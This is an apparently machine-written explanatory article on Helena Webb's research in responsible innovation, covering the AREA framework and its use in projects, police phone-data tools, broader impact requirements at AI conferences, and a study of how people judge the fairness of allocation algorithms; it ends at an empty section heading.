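# Helena Webb on responsible innovation, algorithm auditing and broader impact requirements for AI research

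## Helena Webb's career and the practice of responsible innovation

Helena Webb is a social scientist in the School of Computer Science at the University of Nottingham in England. Webb's research is socio-technical, meaning that it treats a technology and the people, organisations and rules around it as one system. Much of it concerns responsible innovation, a set of practices that aim to steer research and technology towards social benefit while they are still being developed. Nearly all of Webb's publications are co-written, often with ten or more authors in total.

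### Career

Webb studied social and political sciences as an undergraduate at Cambridge, then took a master's in research methods and a doctorate at Nottingham. For the doctorate, Webb studied how doctors and patients talk in specialist obesity clinics, according to the University of Oxford's *Helena Webb* profile. From 2009 to 2014 Webb worked at King's College London, in a research centre that uses video to study how people handle tools and technologies at work. Projects there covered eye care, obesity, electronic health records and robotic surgery. In November 2014 Webb moved to Oxford's Department of Computer Science to study digital wildfires, the rapid spread of harmful content on social media. Later Oxford projects dealt with the fairness of algorithms (UnBias), trust in them (ReEnTrust) and accountable robots (RoboTIPS). Webb also sat on the department's research ethics committee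 and helped develop its undergraduate course on ethics and responsible innovation.

Webb moved back to Nottingham in August 2021. Since then, several of her projects have been funded by the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) Hub, a joint venture of Southampton, Nottingham and King's College London. The Hub coordinates a £33 million national research programme, according to the University of Southampton's *Centre for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* page. Webb's University of Nottingham staff page, *Helena Webb*, also lists newer work. ArcAIArt, on the responsible use of AI in creating, archiving and preserving artworks, runs until spring 2028. A project on AI support for decisions about offers of donor kidneys was due to start in autumn 2025, and builds on an earlier one about explainable models for the same decisions. Two more, on safe and responsible research into online communities (EFRESH)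 and on workplace wellbeing and the internet (W-WATI), were due to end in winter 2025.

### Close analysis of interaction

The obesity and eye-care research used a method whose best-known form is conversation analysis. Researchers transcribe recordings of real encounters, including pauses, overlaps and restarts, then work through the talk turn by turn to establish what each turn does and how the next speaker interprets it. Video also lets them study gaze, gesture and the handling of objects.

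A 2009 article by Webb, subtitled "moral work in the obesity clinic", takes its title from a patient who attributes weight gain to inactivity caused by a knee operation. A questionnaire would record this as a cause of weight gain, but an analyst of interaction also hears the patient answering a criticism that nobody has voiced.

Researchers can study a machine in the room in the same way. A 2017 article by Patel, Webb and colleagues, included in the publications list on University of Oxford's *Helena Webb*, examines deference to smart devices during hospital resuscitation and treats authority as an "interactional achievement". On that view, a device has authority to the extent that staff let its output determine what happens next. A recording can capture the moments when they do, which the device's specification can't show and staff may not remember. Analysis this detailed covers few cases,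 so it cannot show how common a pattern is. The studies of responsible innovation mostly use thematic analysis, a related but looser method in which researchers label passages of a transcript and group the labels into themes.

### Responsible innovation and the AREA framework

In 2013 Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten described four dimensions of responsible innovation: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, based its AREA framework (anticipate, reflect, engage and act) on these dimensions. The European Union promoted a similar approach, responsible research and innovation, in its 2014–2020 research programme, but gave it much less emphasis in the next one. British funders have continued to support responsible innovation.

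In *Implementing responsible innovation*, Stahl, Portillo and colleagues (2024) followed a project that illustrates the four steps. A university team was training an AI model to recognise signs of harm, such as bullying or self-harm, in forum posts from an online counselling service, with a focus on young people.

Anticipation means thinking through the work's intended and unintended effects in advance. For the forum team, this included considering what might follow if it released its software openly and somebody found a harmful use for it. ORBIT, which runs workshops on the framework, explains reflection as examining the researchers' own purposes, motives and assumptions. The team had to consider whether its data carried biases and whether it needed posts by children under 13. Engagement means involving the people the work affects, which here meant the forum's moderators, who read distressing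 material and lacked tools to help them, and its users, through focus groups. Action means changing the work in response. The team changed the scope of its data so that it needed nothing from under-13s, and planned not to release openly the versions of the model with riskier uses.

The four steps have no fixed order. In *Responsible Research and Innovation (RRI) Prompts and Practice Cards*, Portillo, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2023) describe AREA as a collection of related concerns and report that researchers often don't know where to start.

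Research ethics approval is narrower than responsible innovation. Before a study begins, a committee typically checks how the researchers will treat their participants, including consent, confidentiality and the risk of distress. It gives much less consideration to people who never take part in the study but later live with the product, or to whether anyone should build the product at all. Legal compliance also differs from responsible innovation, because the law sets a minimum. The forum team could have tried to meet the legal requirement by obtaining parental consent for the under-13s' posts, but it chose a design that did not use those posts.

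Some researchers whom Stahl and colleagues interviewed equated responsible innovation with research ethics and integrity. Another thought the main difference was that projects set aside time for ethics forms because the forms are compulsory, but may set aside none for thinking about outcomes.

### Monthly workshops inside one project

*Navigating the labyrinth of RI through a practical application* (Zhao, Patel and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of the framework in everyday use. Webb and her co-authors studied their own project, ReEnTrust, whose plans included a "mediation tool", software that would bring users into dialogue with online platforms whose algorithms they distrusted.

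After three rounds of trial and error, the team settled on an hour-long workshop each month. Each partner team had a responsible-innovation lead, who logged the month's activities in a template under the AREA headings, then presented them to the other leads for questions. A project lead with more than five years' experience in the field ran the sessions and trained the other leads. The computer-science lead had no experience in the field. The team recorded seven workshops between September 2019 and January 2021, usually with four people present, and analysed the transcripts for themes.

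Work on a test scenario about online recruitment combined anticipation and reflection. The computer scientists wanted to display certain characteristics of fictional job applicants, but recruitment websites cannot legally ask for many of them. The technical lead explained the problem and the reasoning behind the design, and colleagues from other disciplines then joined the discussion. The technical team rewrote the scenario to avoid the profiles most likely to cause legal trouble.

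The team consulted volunteer advisory groups, one of people aged 16 to 25 and one of people over 65. Members felt that the early scenarios for the tool, which was initially based on a chatbot, contained no real mediation, because the scenarios presented the platform's requirements and gave the user no options. In response, the team replaced the chatbot-like interface with a design that gave users more input.

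The transcripts link each of these two changes in the technology to a particular month's discussion, but it is harder to judge how much the workshops contributed to them. The advisory group raised the complaint about the chatbot, and the programmers might just as easily have heard it in an ordinary project meeting. Zhao and colleagues had no comparison project without workshops, and they did not test whether people trusted the revised tool more than the first one.

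The team also struggled to track the influence of its discussions. Only selected members attended, and the project had no set procedure for sharing the results with everyone else. In the final workshop, one lead said the discussions' spread to the wider team was "quite difficult for us to measure". The same lead wanted each session to begin by checking what had happened to the previous session's decisions. The paper's four recommendations follow from these problems. A project should have committed leaders, include someone in each work package who knows the field, keep a systematic record of what the discussions changed, and expect the process to take some learning.

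### Between the project and the university

Stahl and colleagues, again with Webb as a co-author, met similar problems when they tried to help other people's projects. They interviewed 14 people between July and September 2021. Eight were research fellows, and 12 were working on 12-month projects. They also worked alongside two 12-month computing projects that had volunteered. One was the counselling-forum model, and the other was a new way of capturing consumers' preferences about everyday goods such as packaged food. Members of each project filled in an online self-assessment and joined a workshop that used the Moral-IT cards, a deck of prompts on the ethics of technology. The researchers turned the results into a list of questions, and each project's members would help write their own plan for responsible innovation from that list.

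The plan-writing largely failed. Both efforts ran alongside the projects, and by the time the questions for the consumer-goods team were ready, they were more useful for a possible follow-on project. That team found the exercises very time-consuming but, in hindsight, worthwhile, and said they had helped with its ethics application. The authors concede that their work "had little immediate impact" on what the case projects did. This is slightly at odds with the forum team's decision to drop the under-13s' data, which changed the inputs of a system. They don't report measuring how the finished technology performed in either project.

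Interviewees said responsible innovation is hard to put into practice mainly because of a lack of time and uncertainty about what funders and universities expect. One recalled writing a plan for a grant proposal with only web pages for guidance and having to guess what the framework meant.

The authors conclude from this that success depends heavily on the "meso-level", the layer between a single project and a whole university. Their main example is the research programme, a family of related projects that may last six years and spend up to £5 million. University policy is too general to guide a particular team, and is usually written by people who lack expertise in the team's subject. The team has that expertise, but its project lasts only a year. A programme has the expertise and lasts longer, so it can pay for thinking before a project officially starts, maintain relations with companies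 and patient groups, and offer training with examples from the field.

Responsible AI UK, a programme publicly funded for 2023 to 2028, works in roughly this way. It has a lead and a coordinator for responsible innovation, and asks every project to name its own lead. Stahl and colleagues say their findings partly inspired these arrangements. Even with programme support, most of the teams at an event described in Responsible AI UK's *RRI and EDI into practice* had trouble with stakeholder engagement, particularly with recruiting participants.

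The case for the meso-level is plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly thin. Both programmes in the study already required proposals to address responsible innovation, so the authors never observed a project that lacked such backing. They were also members of the programme they studied, and several of the researchers they worked with became co-authors. The interviews do show that researchers want the kind of help a programme could give. The authors call for more detailed research to confirm the rest.

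### Prompt cards and training

Programme-level help includes a pack of cards that Webb developed with others at Nottingham and Oxford, though she did not co-author the 2023 paper about it. Each card belongs to one AREA step and one of four Ps (purpose, process, people, product), an extension of the framework that Marina Jirotka and colleagues published in 2017. It has a short title, questions to consider and actions a project might take. The first public version had 18 cards, few enough for a group to get through in 20 to 30 minutes.

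Horizon Digital Economy Research's *RRI Prompts and Practice Cards* page describes an hour-long exercise for a project team, ideally with a "critical friend" from outside. The team lays out five black cards as headings and sorts the rest of the deck under them. One heading is for quick wins and another is for important matters that still need action. The team then picks its next steps from the actions printed on the cards under these two headings.

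Portillo and colleagues ran twelve sessions with the first version, averaging 14 people each, and gathered feedback informally. Doctoral students said the cards had raised points about their projects that they had not considered. *Responsible Innovation Prompt and Practice Cards* (Portillo, 2024) reports that by October 2024 the team had given out more than 300 decks in five countries and the cards had featured at over 50 events. All 61 people who had answered a survey by then liked them. Portillo also writes that card sessions changed the course of some publicly funded projects, but does not say what those projects did differently. The numbers show that the cards are popular but do not cover the technologies that came out of the projects.

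Training has a similar gap. Horizon Digital Economy Research offers a teaching kit, EduRRI, built around two short stories about fictional inventions. Most people in the field agree that doctoral students should have some training of this kind. A 2023 article by Stahl, Aicardi and colleagues is about how to assess it. The University of Nottingham's repository list, *Dr Helena Webb's Outputs*, includes the article with Webb's name.

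### A public service: phone data and the police

Webb has applied responsible innovation to policing, where mistakes can send people to prison. *Responsible AI in Policing* (Webb, Fitzroy-Dale and colleagues, 2024) describes HART, a tool that Durham police developed with the University of Cambridge. It used 34 categories of information about a suspect to help officers choose between custody and a scheme that diverts people from crime. Postcode was one of the categories, so the tool risked steering police attention back to areas with high recorded crime. It also tended to label people high-risk, to avoid missing anyone dangerous. Durham police stopped using it in 2021, citing resources.

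The team's own project concerned the data that police copy from mobile phones. Police investigating a crime may copy the phone of a suspect, a witness or the person who reported the crime. Until recently they copied everything by default, including private material irrelevant to the case. With TAS Hub funding, the team developed RIME, an open-source program that exposes only part of a phone's data and lets an investigator filter it by time or contact. The College of Policing's *Trustworthy and useful tools for mobile phone extraction* entry lists Webb as one of four principal researchers and gives the project's dates as April 2023 to July 2024.

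The researchers tried AI for two features. The first sorted messages into categories such as "of evidentiary interest", but suitable training data was scarce because people seldom name crimes outright in their messages. They use slang and emojis, and slang varies by region, so a model trained on one region's usage may treat another's unfairly. The second feature replaces names and numbers with consistent stand-ins to protect third parties until one of them becomes relevant to the case. An established technique for recognising names in text did better than the large language models the team could run on its own machines in 2024, though newer models may have changed that. The team used no AI for phone numbers and email addresses.

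Conversations with people in the justice system revealed obstacles that no software feature would remove. Defence lawyers or prosecutors may insist on a full copy of a phone even when the police would prefer a partial one. Police staff often asked for smaller, more readable reports because some of them open enormous files on old, slow computers. Webb and colleagues conclude that being responsible includes not overstating what AI can do for the police.

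The paper is a short overview that reflects on work in progress. It documents design choices in a real tool, which is more than most of this literature offers, but it gives no accuracy figures for either feature and reports no trial in live police work.

### The box-ticking objection

When a funder asks every applicant for a paragraph on responsible innovation, applicants learn to write one that will satisfy reviewers. The EPSRC allowed at most 200 words. One researcher told Stahl and colleagues that the exercise was "funding driven" and meant covering the angles that reviewers would look for. The cards can serve that purpose as well as any other, and Portillo counts successful grant proposals among the cards' impacts. The same worry applies to the impact statements that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began requiring from authors in 2020.

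These papers respond that the practice has to be continuous. An interviewee whose project held monthly reflection meetings contrasted them with a form that people fill in and forget. Portillo and colleagues warn that going through the cards does not mean a team has finished with responsible innovation. Stahl and colleagues hope that the local research culture of programmes may keep the exercise genuine. ReEnTrust is better evidence than any of these statements because its discussions led to a different interface.

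Most of the interviewees also opposed any formal evaluation that researchers would treat as one more box to tick. Their fear is reasonable, but without formal evaluation funders cannot tell a team that changed its design from one that only wrote a good paragraph. The monthly log that Zhao and colleagues devised, and tried on one project of their own, partly solves this problem because it records discussions and actions that an outsider could compare with the product.

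## Broader impact statements for AI research

In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) began requiring every submitted paper to include a broader impact statement, a section on the possible good and bad effects of the work on society. Authors could write that the section did not apply if their paper was very theoretical.

Six researchers at Oxford examined the rule in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. They asked what such a rule could achieve, what might go wrong and how a conference could make it more likely to succeed. Carina Prunkl was the lead author, followed by Ashurst, Markus Anderljung, Webb, Jan Leike and Allan Dafoe.

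### How the 2020 rule worked

Reviewers checked whether each paper adequately addressed its broader impact, but a weak statement alone was not grounds for rejection. Ethics review was a separate process. A forum post, *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, quotes the call's warning that the conference might reject a submission on ethical grounds "regardless of scientific quality or contribution".

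Technical reviewers could flag a paper for problems such as undue risk of harm or improper use of data. Flagged papers that also had strong technical reviews, thirteen in all, went to a pool of ethics advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic data. According to an account quoted on the blog Computational Complexity (2021), the original technical reviewers, the area chairs who supervise them and the programme chairs all took part in the assessment that led to the rejections.

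NeurIPS received more than 9,400 full papers that year, so the advisers saw roughly one in 700. Almost everyone else who submitted a paper only had to write the statement.

### Comparison with older forms of oversight

Prunkl and colleagues compare the rule with three existing arrangements. Ethics boards, known in the United States as institutional review boards, approve research on human subjects. Some computing conferences, mainly in networking and security, make their own ethical assessment of papers that involve users or their data. Funders such as the US National Science Foundation ask applicants how their research will benefit society.

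| | Research covered | Breadth of impact | Focus | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | All, except very theoretical work | Broad | Positive and negative | Late |
| Ethics boards | Human subjects | Narrow | Positive and negative | Early |
| Other computing conferences | Varies | Narrow | Positive and negative | Late |
| Funders | All | Broad | Mainly positive | Early |

Narrow impacts come from the research process, such as harm to a participant. Broad impacts include what people later do with the results. NeurIPS asked about harm as well as benefit for nearly all research, but only after the experiments were over. None of the four arrangements addresses both broad impacts and harm early in the research.

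Older forms of research oversight have also had problems. Ethics boards deal with a fairly well-defined kind of harm, yet studies find that their decisions vary widely. In 2015 the programme committee of SIGCOMM, a networking conference, considered a paper on internet censorship. The researchers had tested which websites were reachable by using the browsers of thousands of people around the world without their knowledge or consent. After long debate, the committee published the paper with a statement at the top noting the controversy. Prunkl and colleagues conclude that peer oversight can suffer when a research community has not yet agreed on its norms.

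They contrast this with a study of "emotional contagion" on a social network, to which the journal PNAS added an editorial expression of concern under pressure from the research community. In both cases, though, the research was already finished, and the only change was a note attached to it.

### The argument for a requirement

Prunkl and colleagues group the possible benefits under anticipation, action, reflection and coordination, which closely resemble the steps of the AREA framework. They don't present them as a formal argument. The following is a reconstruction of the reasoning that the list relies on:

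- AI researchers can foresee some of the uses and failures of their own work.
- Having to write a statement makes them do so, when many otherwise would not.
- Other people, or the researchers themselves, act on what the statements contain.
- Therefore, requiring statements improves the effects of AI research on society.

AI researchers know the technical limits of their methods better than outsiders do, and they may spot an application years before a regulator hears of it. But the effects of their work are hard to predict because machine learning is a general-purpose technology. The same training method might end up in a medical scanner or a surveillance camera. Even social scientists who specialise in such forecasts find them difficult, and most computer scientists have no training in making them. Prunkl and colleagues worry that asking researchers to write impact statements could trivialise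 ethics, since few people would expect an ethicist to judge whether an algorithm is computationally feasible.

They propose guidance as the remedy, including training, example statements and a pool of ethics experts whom authors could consult. They also concede that very prescriptive guidance tends to produce boilerplate. The premise is only that researchers can foresee *some* effects, which seems safe for applied work but is much less certain for pure theory, as the conference's own exemption implies.

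Having to write a broader impact statement may not make researchers look for the risks of their work. They write under tight deadlines, and time spent on the statement leaves less for the results that get a paper accepted. Company researchers may be under pressure to play down risks that could hurt sales or create legal liability. Motivated reasoning can also lead authors to leave out a risk without meaning to.

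Prunkl and colleagues suggest several incentives for writing good statements. Reviewers and outside experts could assess the statements, conferences could award prizes for good ones, and authors could cite them. These incentives might lead researchers to put more effort into their statements, but they would do little to counter an employer's interests. Prunkl and colleagues address that problem only by saying that the community should look for ways to reduce the legal and reputational consequences of naming a risk.

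A pilot by the EPSRC, the British funder behind the AREA framework, is the hardest case for this premise. It asked nanoscience researchers to submit a risk register with their grant applications, listing possible environmental, health and societal impacts and any ethical concerns. The request was broad, explicit about harm and made before the research began. Owen and Goldberg (2010) found that very few applicants addressed environmental impacts and none addressed future societal impacts. Most wrote about relatively minor risks such as laboratory safety. In interviews, these applicants said they lacked guidance on how to assess impacts and felt "out of their depth".

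Applicants who engaged more with the larger impacts had brought in specialists from other disciplines, and Prunkl and colleagues take this as a reason to offer guidance and outside expertise. They may be right, but a team that recruits such a specialist probably cared about wider effects already, so the pilot can't separate the value of the help from the motivation of the people who sought it. The pilot does show that a direct request, made early and with money at stake, can fail to get scientists thinking about society at all. The premise should therefore be that writing a statement makes researchers look ahead if they have help.

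Broader impact statements could prompt other researchers to work on fixes for the problems described, help policymakers prepare rules sooner, and lead the public to put pressure on companies. Prunkl and colleagues give no example of this happening, which is understandable because the requirement was only about a year old. The late timing of the statements matters most here, because researchers are usually best placed to change their own work, and they have finished it by the time they submit a paper. They can still withhold a dataset or choose a different project next time, but a redesign would take a lot of work. A reassuring statement could also give readers a false sense of security.

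To increase transparency and deliberation, the paper suggests that organisers explain what the statements are for and how reviewers judge them, publish data on the results, and debate in public whether to keep requiring the statements. None of its suggestions would move the exercise to an earlier stage of research.

The authors wrote that success was "by no means guaranteed" and that a conference should start or continue a broader impact requirement only if the benefits outweigh the risks and costs. They left open whether other measures would do more good. The condition is sensible, but nobody had yet measured the benefits, risks or costs.

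### What authors wrote

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section after one year and replaced it with a checklist. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), the programme chairs that year, explained the change in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*. They said authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they discussed it. The checklist covered reproducibility, limitations and research ethics, and asked whether authors had discussed possible negative effects on society. Authors could answer "no" without facing rejection for it. They could put the discussion anywhere in the paper, but it now counted towards the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine.

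In *AI Ethics Statements* (2022), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues analysed the 2020 statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They treated any statement longer than 60 words as a genuine attempt and read the 361 shorter ones by hand. About 10% of papers had in effect opted out, with rates of 25% in theory and 2% in applications. Three-quarters of theory papers therefore included a statement, even though many of their authors could have declined.

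The average statement was 169 words, or about seven sentences. The shortest was "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3 and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on these questions.

The researchers counted synonyms to compare how much attention the statements gave to benefits and harms. Words related to "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, compared with 3.6 for words related to "negative". Words related to "strength" appeared about twice as often as words related to "limitation" (1.3 against 0.6). The researchers call this a crude proxy. An author who mentions a use in healthcare may mean it as a benefit without using any of the positive words.

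These data bear on some of the objections from 2021. Ashurst and colleagues cite a survey that fits the worry about time. The vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on their statement, just under half had spent less than one, and only 16% had sought outside support. Employer pressure is harder to detect. Opt-outs were less common among papers written entirely by industry researchers than among purely academic ones (7% against 11%), but the industry figure rests on eight papers, and a long statement can still avoid an awkward subject.

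In *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research*, Srikumar, Finlay and colleagues (2022) built on the 2021 paper's call for public deliberation with three recommendations. The first was to study whether impact statements lead researchers to change their projects, which word counts cannot show. The second was for conferences and journals in more areas of AI to try different forms of review. The third was to create regular venues where organisers, researchers and people from outside the field could compare experiences. They suggested that a conference new to ethics review might start with voluntary statements, which authors would have less incentive to game.

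Srikumar and colleagues also describe a scheme at Stanford University that starts earlier. AI researchers who apply for certain funding there must identify risks to society and explain how their research design will reduce them, whereas the nanoscience applicants only had to list their risks.

### What conferences require in 2026

The main conferences now take different approaches. Under the NeurIPS (2026) handbook, authors don't need to include a section on broader impacts but should still consider possible harms. Any discussion has to fit within the page limit. NeurIPS will reject a paper without review if its checklist is missing, although "no" is generally an acceptable answer, according to the checklist instructions reproduced in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026).

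Since 2021, NeurIPS has tightened the checklist by requiring a short justification for every answer and publishing the answers with the paper. Authors can still meet the requirement by writing very little. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a statistics paper, answers "No" to the question on broader impacts, with the justification that the introduction briefly mentions a benefit and the paper does not address any negative effects.

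NeurIPS also has a code of ethics, which rules out research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. Reviewers can flag possible violations for ethics reviewers, who then comment on the paper. Only the programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds, and they do so in extreme cases. NeurIPS reported one such rejection in 2021. According to NeurIPS, ethics reviews the following year confirmed problems in 31 submissions, and the ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for four.

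The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has a rule much closer to the original one. Its 2026 call for papers requires a separate impact statement, which does not count towards the page limit. ICML also supplies a ready-made statement for work whose implications are already well established in the field. It reads, in part, that the research has many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Authors may copy it word for word, but ICML warns that this choice will be apparent if somebody later flags the paper for ethics review. The ready-made text saves theorists from having to speculate, but it also lets authors satisfy the rule without the reflection that was supposed to justify it. ICML is more demanding about data, and requires authors who use copyrighted material to address that in the statement.

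The 2027 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which took submissions in September 2026, requires a statement on the use of AI tools. It does not require an ethics statement, but recommends one for papers that raise ethical questions.

Many papers submitted to language processing conferences go through ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing service whose checklist is based largely on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist. Authors must also discuss their work's possible effects on society. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* announced that one of these conferences would publish the checklist answers for accepted papers, partly to encourage authors to think about them more carefully.

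Getting authors to include a section on limitations or ethics is easier than getting them to use it well. *What Limits Us?* (2026) covers 16,067 papers from two language-processing conferences that had made a limitations section compulsory, and only 95 lacked one. In *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers*, a review of five years of work on AI and music, the researchers judged that most ethics statements did not engage effectively with the wider implications of the research.

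### Whether ethics review changes research

Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, looked for changes in the research itself. They studied ICLR because it publishes every submission and review, including those for rejected papers. Among 47,893 submissions, they found 2,498 that reviewers had flagged on ethical grounds, of which 1,857 had been rejected or withdrawn. They then searched for later public versions and confirmed 446 by reading each alongside the original submission. For each pair, they compared the methods or procedures the reviewer had objected to.

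In 217 cases the authors had made no visible change related to the concern. In another 153 they had mainly changed the wording, for example by discussing harms or softening a claim. Only 76 resubmissions, or 17%, had different methods or procedures. These changes included removing identifying details, obtaining consent, adding safety evaluations and restricting access to data.

The team also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, and some of these concessions were missing from the next version. Only three of the 25 researchers invited for interview took part. One of them, who had accepted several criticisms as fair, still described peer review as "really about an editorial process".

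The 17% figure is a rough guide to the influence of ethics review. Some authors may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons, so the flags may have caused the change in fewer than 76 cases. But the study omits projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, as well as flagged papers that ICLR accepted, whose authors may have fixed the problem during review. Some flags were probably mistaken and required no change.

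A flag also differs from an impact statement because it comes from a reviewer with a particular objection. But if a particular objection so rarely changes the methods, a general question at the same late stage is unlikely to change them more often.

The evidence about help before submission is slightly more encouraging. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) reports on a language model that gave NeurIPS authors feedback on their checklist answers. The researchers found signs that it had helped some authors improve their papers, but could not establish that it caused the changes. Of the 52 respondents who gave written comments on the assistant, 20 complained that it was inaccurate. The reported improvements were to papers, and the checklist covers much more than social impact.

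Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper. They also want conferences to review a project's ethics before the full paper is due, while researchers can still change their data collection and experiments. Earlier review would address the problem of lateness, which the 2021 suggestions did not. It would also put AI researchers in much the same position as the nanoscience applicants, who had time to change their plans but lacked the expertise to see what might need changing.

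## Fairness, transparency, trust and auditing in algorithms

From 2016 to 2018 Webb worked on UnBias, a project at the universities of Oxford, Nottingham and Edinburgh about bias in the algorithms behind online platforms. One of its starting questions was "Are algorithms ever neutral?", according to reframe[Tech], a German website that interviewed Webb and Marina Jirotka, the Oxford professor she worked with on the project. The UnBias researchers asked people outside the design team which algorithm they would choose and why, whereas researchers who write impact statements judge their own work.

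### Five ways to assign 34 topics

In *It would be pretty immoral to choose a random algorithm*, Webb, Patel and colleagues (2019) started from a real problem on a university course, where 34 students each needed a different coursework topic from a list of 34. The students had rated every topic from 1 (very unhappy) to 7 (very happy), with 4 meaning indifferent. The researchers devised five algorithms and ran each one on these ratings.

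The algorithms optimise three quantities, alone or in combination. If uᵢ is the rating that student i gave to the topic they received, then:

- Total utility is Σᵢ uᵢ, the sum of the 34 ratings.
- The lowest individual utility is the smallest uᵢ, the rating of the worst-off student.
- Total distance is Σᵢ Σⱼ |uᵢ − uⱼ|, the sum of the differences between students. It counts each pair twice, so two students with ratings of 4 and 6 add 4 to the total.

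| Algorithm | Rule | Total utility | Average rating | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Minimise total distance, but keep at least 70% of the maximum total utility | 168 | 4.94 | 252 |
| A2 | Maximise the lowest utility, but keep at least 70% of the maximum total utility | 185 | 5.44 | 1,454 |
| A3 | Maximise total utility | 213 | 6.26 | 994 |
| A4 | Maximise the lowest utility | 178 | 5.24 | 1,452 |
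| A5 | Minimise total distance | 136 | 4.00 | 132 |

A5 comes closest to equality, but its average rating is exactly 4, "indifferent". Only one set of ratings fits both of its totals: 32 students at 4, one at 5 and one at 3. The students at 5 and 3 each differ by 1 from the 32 at 4 and by 2 from each other, which adds up to 66, or 132 with each pair counted twice. Total distance measures only the gaps between students, so it would also be zero if everybody received a topic they had rated 1.

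A1 requires at least 70% of the maximum total utility. The maximum is A3's 213, so A1 has to reach at least 149.1, which rules out A5's allocation. A1's totals are consistent only with three students at 4, thirty at 5 and one at 6. The typical student goes from indifferent to slightly happy, with a fairly small increase in distance.

The same condition has no effect in A2, because A4's allocation has a total utility of 178, which is already above the 149.1 threshold. A2 and A4 must therefore have the same lowest rating. Their total utilities differ only because more than one allocation achieves that rating, and neither rule determines which one to pick. Both do worse than A3 on total utility and total distance, even though equality plays no part in A3. The only possible reason to prefer them is that they may give the worst-off student a better topic.

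### What the participants chose

The researchers showed these results to 39 people in four groups: nine computer science undergraduates, seven postgraduate or postdoctoral computer scientists, ten people with postgraduate experience in social science or law, and 13 working professionals. Part 1 of the questionnaire gave the totals and graphs of the students' ratings, but not the rules. Participants wrote down their most and least preferred algorithms, with reasons, and then debated their choices for 10 to 20 minutes. Part 2 added a one-sentence description of each rule, and participants chose again and discussed their choices again.

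Participants selected algorithm A3 most often in both parts, 27 times in Part 1 and 24 times in Part 2. They could choose more than one algorithm, and the other four together received almost half of all selections. In Part 2, more people favoured algorithms that combine two criteria, and undergraduates were the most likely to change their minds. None of the quantitative results was statistically significant.

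Transparency is only one possible explanation for the shift. Between their two choices, participants learned the rules, but they also heard other people argue about the options and had more time to think. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate these explanations. To do so, they would have needed some groups that received the rules without a discussion and others that had the discussion without the rules.

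The discussions are more informative than the counts. Participants usually argued on moral grounds, calling options fair, unjust or, in the remark that gave the paper its title, immoral, but they disagreed about what fairness required. One preferred A1 because "at least everyone is slightly happy", although, judging by its totals, three students were only indifferent. Another rejected A5 as unjust because it left at least one person unhappy, which fits the single rating of 3. Others distinguished treating everyone the same from treating them fairly, or said that a student might not deserve a better topic, though none of the five algorithms took merit into account.

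When the researchers asked what else would help them decide, participants often wanted to know more about the students and the course, rather than the algorithms. One thought that an unpopular project was "not that big of a deal". Another pointed out that a low rating might mean mild dislike or that the student would fail the class. This is a good objection to the set-up, because adding up ratings assumes that one student's 2 is as bad as another's, and the ratings alone aren't enough to tell whether it is.

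Participants disagreed on whether a lecturer would do better. One thought the computer "objectively fairer" because a lecturer brings in personal knowledge of the students. Another valued that knowledge, because a lecturer could see a student's potential and explain the decision. A third said that an algorithm is only as unbiased as its programmer.

### Transparency and explanation

Transparency, which people often propose as the remedy for unfair algorithms, did not make the algorithms in this experiment easy for everyone to understand. Participants had the complete results and a plain description of every rule, which is far more than most platforms disclose. One person in the non-technical student group said the technical description was "a bit like gibberish" and that the worked example had helped most. Another followed the description reasonably well, but only because the researchers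 had spent the afternoon explaining terms such as "utility" and "distance". Technical participants asked fewer questions, and the researchers suspect that some did not want to admit confusion in front of their peers.

Publishing a rule is therefore not enough if the people it affects can't use the information. Most of them will never spend an afternoon with a research team, as the participants did. The participants were also a favourable sample, since all were relatively well educated and had some awareness of algorithms, and the professionals already belonged to a stakeholder group for the project. Other people would probably need very different explanations and might prefer different algorithms.

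UnBias also produced materials that people could use without the researchers. *TrustScapes* (Ito-Jaeger, Lane and colleagues, 2023), which Webb co-authored, describes a worksheet for groups to complete in one and a half to two hours. Participants describe an experience of online bias or unfairness, show what matters to them about it, and say how companies and authorities are dealing with it and what they would like to see done. They can stick keywords and sketches onto the sheet to help them with unfamiliar ideas such as filter bubbles.

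The team developed the worksheet with three groups of young people, 37 in all. Many of them felt powerless online and at first found it hard to say what should change. Researchers later used it with 20 people to discuss mental health chatbots, and with 34 specialist advisers to discuss AI in health apps. In the chatbot sessions, a nursing student worried that a chatbot might further isolate people with depression, and a service user objected to companies selling data about people's emotions.

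The worksheets alone sometimes contained too little to analyse. Some online notes were only a few words long, and in the chatbot study the researchers also needed transcripts of the discussion. A companion sheet, MetaMap, lets policymakers and companies reply to what participants wrote. Ito-Jaeger and colleagues say that the results "should" inform policy, but give no example of a policymaker who acted on them. The worksheet is good at getting people to express concerns, but the organisations that could respond are under no obligation to do so.

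### What ReEnTrust planned and delivered

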